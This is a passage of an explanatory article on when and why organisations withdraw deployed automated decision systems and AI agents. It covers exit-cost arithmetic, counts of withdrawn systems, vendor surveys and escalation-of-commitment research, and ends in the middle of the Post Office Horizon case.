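# What history shows about abandoning large automation systems after deployment

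## What does it mean to abandon a system that is already in use?

Governments and firms use automated systems to route luggage through airports, trade shares, store medical records and set the hours of home care that a disabled person receives. Some of these systems work badly, and their owners must decide whether to fix them, put up with them or switch them off, often after spending large sums. Scholars have studied that decision much less than the decision to adopt a system. In *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance*, Soliman and Rinta-Kahila (2020) reviewed the research on why people and organisations stop using information systems. They found 55 studies from 1991 to 2017, only nine of which dealt with decisions by organisations, and no agreement on what stopping means.

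Disagreement over what counts as abandonment affects results. One survey in the review measured the intention to give up Facebook by asking people whether they would delete their account, move to another network or use Facebook less. Someone who intends only to use Facebook less is still a user. The same confusion arises with organisations. A hospital that changes software supplier and a hospital that goes back to paper can both be said to have stopped using a system.

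### The terms

A deployed system is one whose outputs people already use in real operations, beyond a test or a pilot. Many of the disputed ones are automated decision systems, which use fixed rules or machine learning to make decisions about people or help officials make them. A system can be deployed even if it is called an experiment. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Pittsburgh "experimented with" a predictive policing algorithm for over a year before the public learned of it. If officers acted on its predictions during that time, it was deployed. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction. Under *Article 3*, a provider puts a system into service by supplying it for first use for its intended purpose, and a temporary test in real-world conditions is excluded only if it meets conditions set elsewhere in the Act.

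Once a system is deployed, its owner has more choices than keeping it or scrapping it.

| Term | Meaning | Example | Source of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Putting a system's outputs to use in real operations | Several hundred US hospitals ran a model from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis | Johnson and colleagues |
| Repair | Changing a system, or the rules around it, while keeping it | Epic rebuilt the sepsis model with different inputs and a different target | Johnson and colleagues |
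| Pause | Stopping with the intention, or at least the option, of starting again | Organisations put moratoriums on facial recognition after an audit measured racial and gender gaps in its accuracy | Johnson and colleagues |
| Rollback | Returning to an earlier version of the system, or to the earlier way of doing the task | The grocer Lidl reverted to its old inventory systems after seven years of work on a new one | Soliman and Rinta-Kahila |
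| Replacement | Withdrawing one system in favour of another that automates the same task | A company swaps the software that runs its orders and accounts for a rival product | Soliman and Rinta-Kahila |
| Abandonment, or withdrawal | Deciding to stop using a system, as opposed to repairing it | Twitter stopped using an algorithm to crop users' pictures | Johnson and colleagues |

Johnson and colleagues define "abandonment" as a decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of its actual or potential harms. In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) use the word more broadly, for any decision to stop building or using an AI system, whatever the reason and whether before or after deployment. They use "non-development" for systems that nobody starts to build. They also hold that abandonment is neither good nor bad in itself, which seems right, since an organisation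 can drop a useful system because the money ran out. Unlike an unfinished system, a deployed one has people who rely on it, and this reliance causes most of the difficulty of withdrawing it.

In the EU AI Act, taking a system out of service or disabling it is a "recall", while "withdrawal" means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market.

### Another machine, or people again?

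Replacing an automated system and returning its work to people can look alike from outside, because the old system is shut down in both cases, but the organisation needs very different things for each. A replacement requires a supplier, data migration and some retraining, and the work stays automated throughout. Returning the work to people requires enough staff with the skill and authority to do it.

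Soliman and Rinta-Kahila explain the difference in terms of levels. Someone who switches from one web browser to another has given up a product but still uses browsers. Likewise, a society that replaces one automated system with another should not count as having backed out of automating the task.

People affected by a system may care a great deal whether it is abandoned or improved. When an algorithm in Arkansas cut the hours of home care for people on Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, one of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and go back to assessment by humans. A more accurate algorithm would not have met that request. Johnson and colleagues make the same point about surveillance, where a tool that works better may do more damage to civil rights.

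A rollback may restore earlier software, which leaves the task automated, or return the task to the people who did it before. Sometimes it does neither. In 2020 Britain's exams regulator cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic and had an algorithm adjust grades that teachers had proposed. After protests, the exam boards dropped the adjustment and issued the teachers' grades. *The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, argues that the process built for the algorithm outlasted it. The teachers' grades replaced the calculated ones, but schools had prepared them as inputs for the algorithm, and the cancelled exams were not reinstated.

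### What changes once a system is live

Before launch, an organisation with doubts can usually walk away and carry on as before. After launch, the system gains dependencies, which are other systems, processes or groups of people that need its output in order to work. Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had ended in abandonment, and found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms built into bureaucratic decisions. They call this difficulty a "domino effect". When courts struck down algorithms that assessed people for care, officials scrambled to set up a new process, which included training human assessors. Because the 40 cases all have a good public record, they are better evidence of how the effect works than of how common it is. Business research has found a similar pattern. One study that Soliman and Rinta-Kahila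 reviewed found that narrow "shadow systems", which departments run without the central IT office, were more likely to disappear than those embedded across the organisation.

The old method may also be gone. Few organisations pay to keep a fallback, meaning another way of doing the task that is ready for use when the system stops, unless somebody makes them. Staff leave, and those who remain lose practice (deskilling). Frimpong (2026) adds in *AI Debris* that workflows and performance targets adapt to the system, so even willing and skilled staff may be unable to meet targets set with software in mind. His argument is mostly about mechanisms, and he grants that no independent account shows what happened to Amazon's hiring after it dropped a recruiting tool, one of his two cases.

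Switching off a system prevents further wrong decisions but does not correct earlier ones. Johnson and colleagues found that in most cases where an owner abandoned an algorithm after deployment, the owner did not review its past decisions. As far as they could tell, nobody looked again at the rejected CVs. An owner has the same obligations to people already harmed whether or not the system keeps running, so those obligations are not a reason to choose either course. However, the owner may fear that stopping will look like an admission of fault and prompt claims that would otherwise never be made, which is a reason to keep the system running.

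### A simple stopping rule

*A Note on Abandonment Value and Capital Budgeting* (1970) describes a finance rule from the 1960s, proposed by Robichek and Van Horne, that a firm should abandon a project once the value of abandoning it exceeds the present value of the cash the firm still expects from it. A firm can sell a machine it abandons, but an organization that abandons a deployed software system more often has to pay to get out. For such systems, the rule needs to include that cost, as well as any harm the system does to people while it stays in use.

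Suppose the system has T years left to run. Each year it brings a benefit b, costs c to run and does harm h. The best alternative, which may be another system or a team of people, has a net value of a per year. Leaving costs X, the exit cost, which includes contract penalties, migration, retraining and disruption. The owner should withdraw if

T·a − X > T·(b − c − h).

Here is an invented example, in millions of any currency. Let b = 10, c = 4, h = 9, a = 2 and T = 5.

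| Course of action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 5 × (10 − 4 − 9) | −15 |
| Withdraw, if X = 20 | 5 × 2 − 20 | −10 |
| Withdraw, if X = 30 | 5 × 2 − 30 | −20 |
| Continue, as seen by an operator that ignores the harm | 5 × (10 − 4) | +30 |

Withdrawing the system improves matters by 5 a year (from −3 to +2) for five years, so withdrawal is worthwhile only if the exit cost is below 25. At an exit cost of 20, withdrawal is the smaller loss, but at 30, keeping the system is, even though it does more harm than good. Before launch there was no exit cost, so the old way of doing things, if it too was worth 2 a year, was better than the new system even without counting the cost of building it. A high enough exit cost can therefore justify keeping a system a few years after launch that nobody who knew these numbers would have launched.

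The decision can depend on the choice of T. An exit cost of 30 pays for itself after six years, so an operator that looks five years ahead keeps the system. If it repeats the calculation five years later with the same figures, it keeps the system again. Over the decade it loses 30, whereas withdrawing at the start would have cost it 10. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, sets a period of ten years for most proposals that do not involve construction. For a five-year IT contract, it also tells officials to consider what moving to another system at the end might cost. The time to find out X is during that appraisal, while the organisation can still bargain over it.

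The rule leaves out money already spent because it is a sunk cost, which no later decision can recover. If the system cost 100 to build, subtracting that sum from both options makes continuing worth −115 and withdrawing at the lower exit cost worth −110, so the gap is still 5. HM Treasury excludes sunk costs from appraisals for this reason, but it counts the value of equipment that the organisation could sell or use elsewhere. Here, that value would reduce X.

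Furneaux and Wade (2017), in *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, studied what holds organisations back from replacing obsolete systems. Two of the impediments were the risk of the change and investment in the existing system. The risk belongs in X. Money already spent on the system should not count in the decision, though it contributes to what researchers call escalation of commitment, the habit of putting more into a course of action despite evidence that it is failing.

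### When the harm falls on somebody else

The last row of the table is the most troubling. An operator that ignores harm to outsiders values its system at +30 over the five years and the alternative at only 10, so it would keep the system even if leaving were free. To make it withdraw, a penalty would have to make it bear the harm, and a small penalty is not enough. With an exit cost of 20, the operator would have to bear more than 8 of the 9 units of yearly harm before withdrawal looked better to it.

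HM Treasury tells officials to separate costs to society from costs to the public purse, because the second are often only part of the first. Its example is building work that disrupts nearby shops and households. Courts can shift some of the costs back to those who made the decision, but may not reach all of them. Johnson and colleagues note that the state of Arkansas had to pay the whole settlement to the people whose care it had cut, while the outside supplier of the algorithm paid none of it.

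### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a pound in five years' time as equal to a pound today. HM Treasury discounts future costs and benefits by 3.5% a year, which makes withdrawal slightly less attractive because the exit cost comes at once and the gains come later. In the example, the tipping point falls from 25 to about 22.6 if the gains arrive at the end of each year. Effects on life and health are discounted at only 1.5%, so future injuries caused by a system count for more than future financial losses of the same value.

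It also compares only two options. Suppose a repair costing 5 would cut the yearly harm from 9 to 5. Continuing with the repair would be worth 0, which is better than anything in the table. That may be why many of the owners in the study by Johnson and colleagues tried repairs before giving up. But owners choose repairs based on forecasts, and the harm may not fall as predicted.

The larger gap in the rule is uncertainty, because no operator knows h or X exactly. If the exit cost in the example is equally likely to be 20 or 30, withdrawing and continuing are each worth −15 on average, and the rule favors neither. An operator that learns the true figure first can withdraw if it is 20 and continue if it is 30, for an average of −12.5. A study of how to leave is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 2.5, even if the operator ends up staying. Economists call the value of keeping such choices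 open a real option. McDonald (1998), in *Real Options and Rules of Thumb in Capital Budgeting*, observed that most firms did not calculate it explicitly, although it can be a significant part of an investment's value. Pausing the system can give the operator time to learn, provided that somebody can do the work meanwhile. If the system stays on during the wait, the harm continues, and the exit cost may well rise as more processes come to depend on the system and fewer people remember how to do without it.

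Some effects should be left out of the sum. HM Treasury accepts that certain effects have no sensible price and asks officials to describe them in words. Adding up harm also hides who suffers it. A yearly figure of 9 could be a small nuisance to millions or the ruin of a few hundred families. When a system violates people's rights, the exit cost affects how the government stops using it and how long that takes, but not whether it must stop. A Dutch court, for example, ordered the government to stop using an algorithm for detecting benefit fraud because it breached the right to privacy under the European Convention on Human Rights.

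## How often are deployed systems withdrawn, and for what recorded reasons?

Nobody knows how often owners withdraw deployed systems. Calculating a rate requires counting both the systems in use and those switched off, but most governments publish no list of the automated decision systems they run, and firms publish even less. Researchers have built three collections of cases, mostly from public sources, and several companies have recently surveyed firms about AI projects they dropped. The cases and surveys provide fairly good evidence of how withdrawals happen, but poor evidence of how common they are.

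### What researchers have counted

For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated decision systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had cancelled or paused. They asked researchers and campaigners for examples, then searched news reports and official documents. By September 2020 they had found 61 cases, 33 of them in North America. They also studied 12 cases in depth and interviewed 23 people. They chose the countries partly based on which languages the team could read.

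Agencies had put only 31 of the 61 systems into use before stopping them. They dropped nine others after a pilot and three during development. The remaining 18 cases were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, many on facial recognition. Redden and colleagues warn that some police forces under these bans may already have tried the technology through outside suppliers such as Clearview AI, so more than 31 of the systems may have been deployed.

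Johnson and colleagues compiled a list of campaigns from research papers, web searches, conversations with experts and three databases of AI incidents. From it they chose 40 that covered different fields and had enough public documentation for a timeline, and they stopped adding cases when new ones produced no new themes. Owners were still using 16 of the 40 systems. PredPol, a predictive policing product that dozens of American police departments bought, counts as one abandoned system, although only some of its customers dropped it.

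Chappidi and Singh began with the AIAAIC Repository, a crowdsourced public database of incidents involving AI and algorithms, which had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched for 13 words, such as "suspension", "scrapped" and "withdrawal", in the field that records the owner's response, and found 143 matching entries. They excluded 52 that did not involve an AI system, or in which the owner had only changed the system or later brought it back. That left 91 cases of abandonment, 77 of them after deployment. Because incident databases miss projects that end without publicity, they also surveyed 28 people who commission, build or monitor AI systems, who described 12 abandoned systems.

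The collections overlap. Johnson and colleagues also searched the AIAAIC Repository, and both their study and the one by Redden and colleagues include PredPol. Similar findings across the studies may therefore come from the same cases.

### The reasons on record

Redden and colleagues noted every factor they could find behind each decision, so a case can appear in several rows of their count.

| Factor in the decision to cancel or pause | Cases (of 61) |
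|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Government decision about procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |

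The rows, which also cover the bans and the unfinished projects, add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per case. The 31 cases in the first row are not the same group as the 31 deployed systems. For the deployed systems, Redden and colleagues report that 17 of the cancellations involved critical media coverage and 18 resulted from a government review or a legal challenge. These add up to 35, so at least four cases had both.

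The 19 cases classed as "legal action" include nine city council votes to ban a technology and ten legal challenges. Eight of the challenges succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the other the agency gave up its system before a court could rule. These figures can't be used to estimate the chance of winning a lawsuit against a government, because a system usually keeps running after a lawsuit fails and is therefore left out of the collection.

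It is also hard to tell from documents why a system was cancelled. The reason is fairly clear when a court ordered the agency to stop. But a newspaper investigation published a few months before a cancellation may have caused it, or may have reported on a system already in trouble, and Redden and colleagues acknowledge that they could not always tell which. Doubts about effectiveness are the most common reason in the table, ahead of protest and press coverage, but this may partly reflect what agencies prefer to say, because an agency that calls its system ineffective does not have to concede that it treated anyone unlawfully.

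Ethics is much more prominent in the incident records. Chappidi and Singh found ethical concerns in 81 of their 91 cases, with bias in 41 and privacy or security also in 41. They found a lack of money, computing power or expertise in only four. (For the other kinds of reason, the text of their paper and its summary table disagree. Organisational priorities, for instance, account for three cases in one and ten in the other.)

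The practitioners' answers showed nearly the opposite pattern. Only three of their 12 cases involved an ethical concern, while nearly all involved trouble building the system, such as data that nobody could label or performance that fell short. Respondents also mentioned changed priorities, too little support from managers, and finding that buying a tool was cheaper or easier than making one.

Much of this contrast comes from how a case gets into each source. Contributors add cases to an incident database because somebody has reported a harm or a controversy, so a high share of ethical concerns is almost guaranteed. Outsiders can also see protests more easily than budgets. When Stanford University took down Alpaca, a language model that critics faulted for producing misinformation, its spokesperson cited the cost of keeping it online. The reason a researcher recorded would have depended on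 whether they had read only the critics or asked the university. Few of the owners that Johnson and colleagues studied explained their decisions, and the researchers suspect that pressure from shareholders and financial forecasts also influenced some cases without leaving a public trace.

The two sources also cover different stages of a system's life. Most of the incident cases had gone live, but only one of the practitioners' 12 had, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance. The respondent mentioned possible misinformation and overreliance on the chatbot, but also changed priorities, low use in the pilot, a slow timetable and the lack of an agreed measure of success. Systems that outsiders have never seen rarely attract protest, so this comparison cannot show whether insiders and outsiders see different reasons or whether the reasons change after launch. Probably both are true,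 and cost matters more in the withdrawal of live systems than the incident records suggest, but 12 cases from volunteers are weak evidence for that.

### Why some withdrawals take days and others years

Johnson and colleagues were more interested in the course of events than in counting reasons. They divide a campaign into six phases:

- **Discovery:** the public learns that a system exists, or that it does harm.
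- **Diagnosis:** critics gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or requesting documents about its design.
- **Dissemination:** they spread what they have found, through the press, social media or demonstrations.
- **Dialogue:** the owner responds to its critics, whether by denying the problem or by accepting it.
- **Decision:** the owner, or a body with power over it, decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it alone.
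- **Death:** the organisation moves away from an abandoned system, and people it harmed may seek redress.

Phases can repeat, overlap or never happen. The US National Eating Disorders Association went through most of them in a week. Its chatbot, Tessa, had been running since February 2022. In May 2023 a news report revealed that the association had dismissed its helpline staff and meant to direct people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots of Tessa giving advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. An association vice-president accused her of lying, and two days after the post the association announced that it would shut Tessa down.

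The Jordanian government launched Takaful, a cash assistance programme that uses an algorithm to assess poor households, in May 2019. Human Rights Watch began interviewing residents in October 2021. A year later, it learned that officials had responded to complaints by changing the algorithm to predict only who was eligible, and no longer how much they should get. The group published its findings in June 2023. The algorithm was still running when Johnson and colleagues wrote, and the government would not release the algorithm's poverty indicators.

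They draw seven factors from such timelines. One is whether the people affected by a system are its users or its subjects. Consumer products were abandoned faster because the people affected were users. Anyone could open Tessa, see what it said and take a screenshot. A person whose file a police officer or social worker runs through a scoring tool may never learn that the tool exists, and cannot test it or refuse to use it.

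Public notice is another factor. The public learned of Pittsburgh's predictive policing pilot from a paper that the researchers involved published in October 2018. The city did not announce that the pilot was over until June 2020, after students had organised a petition. Missouri, by contrast, published its plans for an algorithm to allocate home care before using it. Legal aid groups and outside researchers then worked with home care nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients, and the state abandoned the plan before the algorithm affected anyone's care.

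Secrecy delays the first request to stop using a system, while dependencies delay the shutdown after the owner has agreed to it or a court has ordered it. Johnson and colleagues advise owners to keep dependencies few and to budget in advance for a back-up.

The other four factors are whether the owner openly states what the system is for, whether independent auditors can access it, how visible the criticism is, and how ready regulators and lawmakers are to act. Visible criticism can have a quick effect. Oregon's human services department decided to halt a child welfare screening tool two weeks after an Associated Press story, although the pilot had been running for four years. Court cases took much longer than bans or voluntary decisions, possibly in part because only the most stubborn owners end up in court. Lawyers for people on Medicaid in Idaho spent 2,000 hours on their case.

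Johnson and colleagues identified these factors by comparing systems that were withdrawn within days with others that took months or years, so the factors are better evidence about how quickly a withdrawal happens than about whether it happens. The factors also tend to occur together. A chatbot is usually a stand-alone product that its users know about and can post about, whereas a benefits algorithm is often embedded in an agency's work, hidden from its subjects and closed to auditors. Forty cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most.

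### Why none of this is a rate

Several fractions in these studies resemble withdrawal rates but are not. In Redden and colleagues' study, 31 of the 61 cancellations came after deployment, but this count leaves out every system that agencies kept. The 24 in 40 from Johnson and colleagues depends on which campaigns they chose. The 91 in 2,109 from Chappidi and Singh, about 4%, is a share of incident reports, and one system can cause many incidents. Their search for 13 words in one field will also miss withdrawals that contributors described differently or that happened after the last update.

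Relying on news reports and campaigners can greatly distort researchers' picture of how often systems are withdrawn and why. Suppose a country's agencies have deployed 1,000 systems and withdrawn 50 of them, 40 quietly because of cost or poor performance and 10 after a public scandal. Researchers who rely on these sources will find most of the scandals but few of the quiet withdrawals, and they will hear about a system still in use only if somebody is campaigning against it.

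| | All systems | Systems the researchers find |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn quietly | 40 | 4 |
| Withdrawn after a scandal | 10 | 9 |
| Still in use | 950 | 9 |

The true withdrawal rate is 5%, but in the researchers' collection it is 13 in 22, or 59%, almost the same as in the study by Johnson and colleagues. Scandals led to a fifth of all withdrawals but 69% of those in the collection. If agencies had quietly withdrawn 400 systems and the researchers had still found only four of them, the collection would contain the same 22 cases, but the true rate would be 41%.

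Even with a complete list of systems, the withdrawal rate would differ depending on whether one counted products, contracts or organisations. One product can have dozens of customers, as PredPol did, and Redden and colleagues treat several British local authorities that stopped checking benefit claims with automated risk scores as a single case study.

Public registers could supply the missing number of deployed systems. Redden and colleagues recommend them for all levels of government, and cities including Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York already had one when they wrote. To calculate a withdrawal rate, researchers would need a register that records when each system started and stopped, and officials would have to keep retired systems on it.

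### What firms tell surveys

Unlike a collection of scandals, a survey can include firms that have never abandoned a system as well as firms that have. The published surveys are worded in ways that lose much of this advantage.

S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025) reports that 42% of companies were abandoning most of their AI initiatives, up from 17% a year earlier. The online survey of 1,006 respondents, held in October and November 2024, asked what percentage of their organisation's AI projects in proof of concept "are abandoned before production", and the average answer was 46%. Both figures therefore concern projects that never went live, so neither is a withdrawal rate. Both also depend on what each respondent knew. S&P Global sells market research, so it has less to gain from a high failure rate than a company selling a remedy. Its respondents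 most often named doubts about accuracy and tight budgets as challenges, which is similar to what practitioners told Chappidi and Singh about their unfinished systems.

A much higher figure does concern deployed systems. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026), a news report from June, states that 74% of enterprises had rolled back a customer-facing AI agent, and the trade publication CX Dive also put the share at three-quarters. The figure comes from Sinch, which sells messaging and voice services to businesses. Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026) describes a survey of 2,527 managers and executives that the company paid for in January 2026. An independent panel recruited them from firms with at least 1,000 employees in ten countries. The survey excluded firms that neither used nor planned to use AI to communicate with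 customers.

For *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), Sinch asked respondents whether a deployed AI agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". About 31% of respondents said yes because of leaked personal data, 21% because of false statements by the AI or a risk to the brand, 17% because they could not audit what the agent had done, and 6% for another governance reason. Another 23% said no, and 3% did not know.

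The first problem is that the 74% applies only to firms that had put an agent into production. Sinch's *Pilot purgatory is over* (2026) reports that 62% of enterprises have agents in production, so the 74% amounts to about 46% of all the firms surveyed.

The survey's headline figure also measures the share of firms that have rolled back an agent, not the share of agents rolled back. The question covers a firm's whole history, so a single rollback is enough for a firm to answer yes. If a firm has run ten agents, each with an independent one-in-eight chance of a rollback at some point, the chance that it has rolled back at least one is 1 − (7/8)¹⁰, or about 74%. The survey could therefore have produced the same figure even if most agents had run without interruption.

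The question also covers both rollbacks and shutdowns, so a firm that restored last week's version for an afternoon gives the same answer as one that went back to human staff permanently. Every yes requires a governance failure, so a firm that withdrew an agent because it cost too much, or because customers ignored it, could not answer accurately. The respondents are insiders describing live systems, a group almost absent from the survey by Chappidi and Singh, but they could not give the reasons that insiders gave in that survey.

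Among firms that called their safeguards fully mature, the share was 81%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which lets a firm notice failures that others miss. That is plausible, but a firm may also have built its safeguards after a rollback, or may run more agents. Sinch's results for financial services fit the last explanation, since the firms there with the most mature safeguards were also the furthest along in deployment.

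Sinch benefits from the idea that AI agents fail because they lack good infrastructure. Cloud Communications Alliance's *Sinch Research Reveals the AI Production Paradox, Podcast* presents the company's services as a foundation for this kind of customer communication. The survey used an outside panel, which reduces the risk of sampling only Sinch's own customers, but its questions could still have favoured one explanation. The survey is reasonable evidence that many large firms have at some point pulled back a customer-facing agent. It does not establish that most of these agents fail or that the firms abandoned them.

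Other vendors use even looser categories. Transcend's *The hidden force behind every stalled AI initiative* reports that 81% of enterprises had "delayed, scaled back, or abandoned" an AI project in the previous year, based on a survey of more than 220 senior IT leaders. A project that slipped by a month counts the same as one that was scrapped. Transcend sells software for managing customer data, and it blames the failures on poor customer data.

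*Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) describes a newer round of the S&P Global survey, in which many AI initiatives were stuck in limited deployment even though firms thought most projects delivered value. A system that a firm neither extends nor switches off does not appear as a withdrawal in any of these surveys.

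## Why do organisations keep failing systems running?

Some organisations keep a failing system running because their managers are reluctant to stop, and others because they have no way to stop. Researchers know much more about this reluctance, which they have studied since the 1970s under the name "escalation of commitment". *Cutting Your Losses*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a typical case, a child support computer system that California commissioned in 1992 under a $75.5 million contract, to be finished in three years. By 1995 the system was still incomplete and its estimated cost had grown to $260 million.

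California may have had good reasons at each step to think that the next payment would finish the job, so a growing bill does not prove that anybody behaved irrationally. To find out whether people spend more on a project because it is failing, researchers have to compare it with an identical project that is doing well, which they can rarely do outside a laboratory.

### Staw's experiment

Barry Staw, an organisational psychologist, made that comparison in 1976 with 240 students at the University of Illinois. Each student played a financial executive at an invented company whose profits were falling. Some chose which of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products, would get an extra $10 million for research and development. The others learned that a different executive had already chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results. Some saw the chosen division return to profit while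 the other sank further, and the rest saw the reverse. Finally, each student divided another $20 million between the divisions. Staw measured commitment by how much went to the division that had received the first $10 million.

*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) describes an experiment by Staw in which 119 students chose a division to fund and later decided how much new money to give it. Students who saw bad results from their choice gave the division 64.8% of the new money, about $13 million, while those who saw good results gave it 46.0%, or $9.2 million. The gap was smaller among other students, who had inherited someone else's choice. Staw concluded that people invest more in a bad decision to justify having made it.

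Armstrong and his co-authors object that a sound investor considers what the next dollar will earn, and the students could not work that out from past sales and profits. A loss-making division might be hopeless, or it might be the one that most needed research. The experiment therefore showed that the students treated failing and successful choices differently, but not that they chose wrongly.

### What happened when others repeated it

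The table shows results from several versions of the experiment, all for people who had made the first decision themselves.

| Study | Share of new money to the original choice after bad results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| Staw (1976) | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Singer and Singer (1980s) | 46% | Not tested |
| Armstrong and colleagues, first advertising experiment | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Dhanda and colleagues | 42% | 57% |

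Armstrong's team expected to find escalation, meaning that people would put more money into their original choice after bad results than after good ones. They used Staw's original materials but replaced research spending with spending on advertising or product design. In five of their seven comparisons, which had 365 participants in total, people put in less after bad results. Averaged over all seven, they put in 54.1% of the money after bad results and 55.2% after good ones. Singer and Singer, whose work Armstrong's team reviewed, had kept closer to Staw's experiment and repeated only the condition in which he had found the strongest effect. Their 96 participants put 46% of the money into their original choice.

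Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran a Polish translation of Staw's experiment with a final sample of 365 people. Participants gave more to the division that was doing better, regardless of who had chosen it. Staw had asked the students responsible for the first choice to explain it in writing, but the researchers left this step out because it could affect people's memory of the case. If people escalate in order to justify themselves, writing a justification may help produce the effect, so this failure to replicate counts a little less against Staw than it first appears to.

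The closest replication partly supports Staw. In *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment and Regret Aversion* (2025), Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues gave Staw's materials to 400 people recruited online. After good results, people gave $11.5 million to a division they had chosen and $9.0 million to one somebody else had chosen. After bad results, they gave $8.4 million and $7.0 million. People favoured their own choices in both situations, but bad results led them to give less, the opposite of what Staw found. Their preference for their own choices was also no stronger after bad results, although self-justification predicts that it would be.

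Even the part that held up could reflect a difference in what the two groups believed about the company, rather than anyone defending a past decision. Somebody who picks the consumer division presumably thinks it has better prospects, while somebody assigned another executive's choice may have preferred the other division from the start.

Other tests also gave partial support. The experiment in Martens and Orzen's *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (2021) followed the usual rules of experimental economics. People reacted differently to negative feedback when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one failed replication of Staw and one with mixed results, but omits the 2025 study.

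This evidence only weakly supports the idea that failure makes people spend more, but it better supports the idea that people are attached to what they chose. That attachment may be enough to keep a deployed system running. Staw's participants had to decide where $20 million would go, whereas a live system runs until somebody decides to stop it. A manager who would never invest more in the system can still keep it going for years by putting off that decision.

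### How often do IT projects escalate?

The usual estimate is 30–40%. *Making IT Project De-Escalation Happen* (Mähring, Keil and colleagues, 2008) traces it to a survey that Mark Keil and Joan Mann published in 1997. The Information Systems Audit and Control Association sponsored the survey, and the respondents were people who audit and control information systems. A later article, *De-Escalating IT Projects*, repeats the figure and credits it to Keil, Mann and Rai.

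Auditors were a sensible choice for the survey because they see inside projects and have less reason than project managers to describe a failure as a delay. But they may also see more of the troubled projects, which would push the estimate up. The 30–40% figure is the share of projects that they judged to have escalated to "some degree", which can cover anything from a few wasted months to a disaster.

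The figure is also nearly thirty years old and covers IT projects in general, so it doesn't show what share of live systems their owners should have switched off. But it suggests that the behaviour is common enough to plan for, even if the true figure is half as large.

### Causes beyond one person's pride

Researchers usually sort the causes of escalation into features of the project, the psychology of those in charge, their relations with other people, and the organisation around them.

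Failure is hard to recognise in some projects. Research or new software often costs money for years before it brings any in, so a manager can learn little from early losses. Mähring and colleagues suggest that IT projects are especially vulnerable because software is abstract and its development uncertain. Unlike an unfinished bridge, an unfinished program may appear nearly done for a long time. Armstrong's team tested part of this idea, that people escalate when they think it is too early to judge, by giving some participants quarterly instead of annual results. In the two advertising experiments, the participants with quarterly results escalated more, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

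People also misread the evidence. A manager whose project used to do well may be slow to accept that the benefits have stopped, or may think, as gamblers do, that a good result is due after a run of bad ones. Neither error depends on guilt about having chosen the system, so both can affect a manager who inherited it as well as one who bought it.

A manager who stops a project can also lose the respect of colleagues. Mähring and colleagues describe case studies by Isabelle Royer in which the champions of failing projects tried to discredit people who were looking into ways out. Royer thought such projects survive because people share a belief that they cannot fail, though this explanation fit some of her cases better than others. In a laboratory experiment by Heng and others, people were more willing to abandon a failing course of action when a superior offered to share the blame, provided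 that not too much money had already been spent.

Incentives can also keep a failing system running, even when the decision-maker is not biased. *Escalation of Commitment and CEO Departures* (Chulkov and Barron, 2021) models a chief executive who knows more about an investment than the firm's owners do. The executive can hide an early mistake by continuing to invest, then leave before the outcome becomes public. Because continuing benefits the executive at the firm's expense, training the executive to recognise the sunk cost fallacy would not change the decision.

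### Horizon: when admitting a fault reopens old cases

Britain's Post Office had a stronger incentive to keep quiet than protecting a manager's reputation. Its branches began using Horizon, an accounting and sales system that Fujitsu supplied and ran, in 1999. Many branches belong to subpostmasters, self-employed people whom the Post Office held liable for missing money. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded repayment, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at about 1,000.

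Evidence of faults reached the Post Office early and kept coming.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | An expert in a civil case reported that the Horizon technology in a branch at Cleveleys, Lancashire, was defective. The Post Office later settled the case. |
| 2009 | The trade publication Computer Weekly published the accounts of subpostmasters who blamed Horizon for their shortfalls. |
| July 2013 | Second Sight, a firm of investigators that the Post Office had hired, reported that two defects had affected 76 branches. |
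| July 2013 | A barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who gave expert evidence had not told the courts about bugs he knew of. |
| December 2019 | The High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. |
| 2024 | Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more. |

A public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”* reports that he was satisfied that senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, although witnesses had been very reluctant to accept this. He found that the Post Office still "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" while it prosecuted people,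 according to Payne (2025) in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*.

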